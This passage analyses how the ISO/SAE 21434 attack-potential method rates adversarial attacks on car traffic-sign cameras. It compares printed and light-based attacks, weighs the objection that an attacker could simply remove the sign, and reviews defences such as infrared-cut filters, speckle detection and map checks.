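| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

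A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For example, Pickford and colleagues scored an attack that copies a car's electronic key. They gave it 3 points for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for the window of opportunity and 7 for equipment. The total of 14 makes its feasibility medium, but one point less would have made it high.

Published scales for elapsed time differ. Röttgermann and colleagues use the three-year scale. *Risk Assessment Graphs* gives 17 points for up to six months' work, as the six-month scale does, while *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10. The standard's scores are only an example, so a company can use any of these scales.

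The knowledge levels describe who has the information. Anyone can find public information. Organisations such as a carmaker and its supplier share restricted information with each other. Only certain teams in a company have confidential information, and only a few individuals have strictly confidential information. For a windscreen camera, the resolution on a supplier's product page is public. The full datasheet of an automotive sensor is usually restricted. The rule that sets the exposure is probably confidential, and the key that decrypts the recognition model's weights is probably strictly confidential.

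### Two attacks, with only the knowledge score changed

The scores in this example are the author's illustration and don't come from any published assessment.

The first attack is a printed pattern that the attacker designs on a surrogate model. It takes up to a month (1 point on the three-year scale, 4 on the six-month scale) and requires a proficient attacker (3 points). The attacker needs a few undisturbed minutes at the sign, which counts as an easy window of opportunity (1 point). The only equipment needed is a computer and a printer (0 points).

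The second attack resembles GhostStripe, which uses a flickering lamp to put coloured stripes on the sign in the camera's image. It takes up to six months (4 or 17 points), an expert (6) and bespoke equipment (7). The window of opportunity is moderate (4) because the car has to pass at a suitable distance and in suitable light.

| Knowledge the attacker needs | Printed pattern, three-year scale | Printed pattern, six-month scale | Light attack, three-year scale | Light attack, six-month scale |
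|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5, high | 8, high | 21, low | 34, very low |
| Restricted | 8, high | 11, high | 24, low | 37, very low |
| Confidential | 12, high | 15, medium | 28, very low | 41, very low |
| Strictly confidential | 16, medium | 19, medium | 32, very low | 45, very low |

In this example, the attacker's knowledge can change the rating by at most one level. The high band is so wide that, on the three-year scale, the printed pattern stays in it unless the attacker needs strictly confidential information, and an attacker with a surrogate doesn't need any. For the light attack, the choice of time scale matters more than knowledge, because it changes the total by 13 points while knowledge can add at most 11.

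Assessors could disagree about the right knowledge score for the light attack. An assessor who scores the secrecy of the exposure rule would probably choose "confidential", which gives a rating of very low on the three-year scale. But the GhostStripe attacker never learns the rule and instead estimates the exposure from the surrounding light. An assessor who scores what the attacker needs from the manufacturer would therefore choose "public", which raises the rating to low. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* takes the second approach to attacks on vehicle electronics, scoring knowledge as public throughout because outsiders carried out those attacks without confidential information. The second approach seems better, since the scores for elapsed time and expertise already include the work of measuring a camera.

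Ratings also go out of date. In the examples in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, advances in what experts know change the combined score for time and expertise by up to 16 points, enough to move some attacks from very low feasibility to high. Röttgermann and colleagues add that the scores depend on expert judgement, so the same attack can get different ratings from different assessors. They also compared the method with a simpler one that companies often use, across all 256 combinations of scores for the four factors other than time. The two methods gave the same rating in 189 (74%) and never differed by more than one level.

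### How a survey of camera attacks used the method

In their 2024 survey of the camera's image-processing chain, Kühr and colleagues sorted attacks into eight classes and used ISO/SAE 21434 to give each paper a risk value. They didn't rate the classes themselves, but combining two of their tables shows how the papers in each class did. (They write that they rated 35 papers, but their table lists 38.)

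| Class of attack | Papers | Risk values, from 1 (lowest) to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected or displayed patterns | 4 | 1, 3, 5, 5 |
| Printed images, stickers and objects | 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Light aimed at a camera or an object | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference | 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Attacks on image processing | 6 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| Rolling-shutter attacks | 7 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
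| Digital changes to the image | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Attacks that delay processing | 1 | 1 |

The values differ so much within most classes that readers can't infer much about an attack's risk from its class alone. Light attacks generally score higher than printed ones, the opposite of the illustration above, in large part because of how the team adapted the method.

The team left out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware, which in their view distorts what that factor means. They kept the same bands, so attacks that take years to develop can look easier than they would under the full method. They replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack. For knowledge, they gave 0 points to black-box attacks, 5 to gray-box and 11 to white-box. Their risk value then follows from impact $I$ and feasibility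 $F$, each on a scale from 1 to 4:

$$R=\max\left(\mathrm{round}\left(5\cdot\frac{I\cdot F}{16}\right),\,1\right)$$

(The printed formula has a misplaced bracket, but the team's risk matrix matches this version.)

The knowledge scores can make printed attacks look less feasible than they are. Researchers often design a sticker with full access to a model, so the survey gives the attack 11 points for knowledge, the same score as for strictly confidential information. But if the attacker downloads the model and relies on the attack transferring to the car, none of that information comes from the carmaker. SIB, one of the three hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues later tried on production cars, received a risk value of 2, with major impact and low feasibility. Without the 11 points, its feasibility would be high and its risk value 4. The scores can also overstate the feasibility of black-box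 attacks that need an oracle, which get 0 points for knowledge even if the attacker would have to take apart a car's computer to build the oracle.

### What the ratings leave out

The higher value for SIB would still be hard to reconcile with its results on production cars, where it succeeded in one of ten combinations. Neither the standard's five factors nor the survey's four include the probability that the attack works. Similarly, the survey gave a 4 to *Rolling Colors*, the laser attack on traffic lights, although it worked in only 25 of 88 roadside trials.

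Defenders of the method could reasonably reply that the points measure the effort behind a *successful* attack, so a printed pattern that usually fails should score higher to cover the extra work of finding one that succeeds. But the correction may be small. If the attacker rents a car of the right model to test the signs, and the car counts as specialised equipment, the illustrative total on the three-year scale rises from 5 to 9, which still gives a high feasibility rating.

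The method also doesn't account for whether anyone would want to carry out the attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and looked for reasons they might pose little risk. One reason was that academics had attacked a real system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would attack it.

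### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case against the stop-sign scenario in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every recognition model, in any light and from any angle. A subtle pattern takes effort and expertise and might not transfer to the car's software.

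"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also argues that self-driving cars have to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians sometimes wear shirts with road signs on them. A car that is safe in these situations should also be fairly safe against a sticker. The paper is mainly aimed at research on defences against tiny changes to images, and it reports finding no compelling example of a real product where an attacker would *need* a change that nobody could detect.

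The attack-potential scores support the objection, since lower scores mean easier attacks. Removing a sign would score about 1 point, for an "easy" window of opportunity, while the printed pattern scored 5 or 8. The final rating hides this difference because the method rates the feasibility of both attacks as high.

The difference is clearer when the comparison includes the chance of success. If one attempt costs $C$ and works with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $C/p$. The hiding attacks on four production cars succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations, so an attacker who tried a new combination each time would need about 15 attempts on average, while an attacker who removed the sign would need only one.

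For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, or adversarial examples more generally, in a real attack. A gradient shows an attacker how to change an input so that a model makes a mistake. The team then looked at about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that phishers have known for decades.

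Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last, so fewer queries don't necessarily mean less human work. They conclude that real attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal. They also found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those covered only expenses.

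This evidence comes from phishing rather than driving. An incident database also contains only attacks that somebody recognised, and an infrared spot on a sign would be easy to miss. The team's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their finding and describes simple, untargeted changes as the most practical attacks. On roads, the closest parallel is McAfee's black-tape attack, which the researchers found largely by trial and error on a real car.

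### Whether invisibility, timing and scale answer the objection

Sato and colleagues point out that people can notice and react to stickers and visible projected light, but can't see infrared light. This argument is weaker for cars with a human driver, because an infrared spot leaves the sign legible and an attentive driver will still stop. A bag over the sign is more dangerous in these cars because it hides the sign from the driver as well as the car.

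Invisibility helps more if nobody in the car is watching for signs, or if the attacker wants the attack to last. Road users may report a missing stop sign within hours, but they won't report one that looks normal. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. But the equipment is visible, and in the tests it was on or near the sign.

A better reason to tamper with a sign instead of removing it is that some attacks can target particular vehicles, whereas a missing sign affects everyone. According to Kühr and colleagues, an attacker can leave their infrared display spinning on the sign and switch on its lights only for chosen vehicles. Other attacks are less selective than they sound. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day and mislead cameras when headlights shine on them. An attacker can use these patches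 to limit the attack to night but not to single out a vehicle, because every car has its headlights on at night.

Even with the display, the attacker must know when the victim will arrive and that the victim's camera lacks an infrared-cut filter. The camera of any similar car nearby would also pick up the pattern. The misreading also has to cause harm before the driver or another system corrects it. The effort might be worthwhile for someone who wants one particular crash to look like a software error, but such attackers are much rarer than the vandals in most threat models.

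An attacker can design one pattern and use it against every car with the same software, but somebody still has to visit each sign to put the pattern up. Removing signs requires the same visits but no design work, so it is easier whether the attacker targets one sign or a hundred. Scale would matter if an attacker could show false signs on many electronic displays without visiting them. Gupta and Passerone cite research in which such displays showed cars incorrect speed limits, but an ordinary picture of a speed limit sign might be enough for that, without any optimisation against a model.

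The objection that an attacker could simply remove the sign is strong against attacks that only hide a sign. It is weaker against an attack that makes a car read a false speed limit while the driver sees the correct one, because removing the sign wouldn't have that effect.

### Defences that remove something the attacker needs

The infrared laser and rotating display attacks assume that the camera can see their light. An infrared-cut filter blocks that light, whatever the attacker knows about the recognition software. Although the camera loses night vision with a filter, Sato and colleagues recommend that companies either use one or deploy another adequate defence. Security cameras often have a filter that moves aside at night, but in a car this would remove the protection when infrared attacks work best. A filter also doesn't stop attacks that use stickers or visible light.

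The team instead looks for the laser's grainy speckle pattern. Within the part of the image that contains the sign, the program picks out the false colours that infrared light produces on that camera. It then checks how sharply brightness varies between neighbouring pixels and raises an alarm if more than 1% of the region has this fine grain.

Sato and colleagues tested the detector on 75 attacked and 75 ordinary images by day, and the same number of each at night. It detected 96% of the attacks by day and 92% at night, and raised false alarms on 2.7% of ordinary images by day and 6.7% at night. The paper's summary pairs the daytime detection rate with the nighttime false-alarm rate. The false alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. If one sign image in 10,000 were under attack, only about one daytime alarm in 280 would be real. A car could require alarms in several frames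 before it reacts, but the same sign may well cause false alarms in frame after frame.

All the images came from one camera, and the team had measured the colours on it beforehand. The method also depends on laser light, but the rotating display uses LEDs, which don't produce the same speckle. For that display, Kühr and colleagues propose a different software check, based on how infrared light appears on a particular sensor.

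An attacker who knows about such a check can try to avoid it, which is the reason Sato and colleagues gave for not testing earlier defences of that kind. They instead tested PatchCleanser, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. In tests with simulated infrared attacks, it lowered the classifiers' average accuracy from 95% to 82% on ordinary signs and from 29% to 4% on attacked ones. The method assumes that a classifier can still recognise a partly covered object, but covering part of a digit on a speed limit sign can change the number.

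A stronger sensor can also undermine the assumption that bright light will blind the camera. In a single test by Kühr and colleagues, a laser shone into a camera from just below a stop sign 10 metres away. The detector missed the sign in the ordinary image but found it with 99% confidence when the camera merged several exposures. However, merging exposures can also enable other attacks, and Domeke and colleagues later targeted it with pulsed light.

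If a car checks signs against a map, an attacker can't assume that the camera is its only source of information. Map checks are also the only defence here that helps when someone has removed the sign, because the map can still show that the junction should have one. They don't work as well for new or temporary signs, which may be missing from the map, and a car that followed the map instead of the signs could ignore a genuine speed limit at roadworks. For speed assistance, a European rule gives real numerical signs precedence over the map, which limits what the map can do. In 2024, Kühr and colleagues found that researchers had hardly explored another option, roadside transmitters that send the sign's meaning to the car digitally.

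### Whether keeping specifications secret helps

A carmaker could also try to limit what an attacker knows by publishing less about its cameras. Under the attack-potential method, this can improve a rating without any change to the car. In the illustration above, the light attack's rating drops from low to very low on the three-year scale if the attacker really needs confidential information.

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers have since applied this principle to security in general, assuming that the design will become known and relying on a small secret that is easy to change. A camera's filter and lens are a poor secret by this standard. Every car with the same camera has them, anyone who buys that camera used can measure them, and the carmaker would have to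 replace the hardware to change them after a leak.

Secrecy still makes an attacker spend some time and money, and it may deter someone who would have done no more than read a manual. But it also hinders researchers who want to make cars safer, and it leaves buyers with no easy way to find out whether a car's cameras are sensitive to infrared light.

A new random choice that the camera makes for each image would fit Kerckhoffs's principle much better. Kühr and colleagues mention one such defence against rolling-shutter attacks, a sensor that randomises how it reads out the image. Even if the manufacturer published how this works, an attacker with an identical camera couldn't predict where a stripe would fall in the victim's next image. But carmakers would need new sensors, and Kühr and colleagues found that improvements at this level often take a lot of effort. Random readout also wouldn't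 stop a printed pattern, which doesn't depend on the camera's timing.
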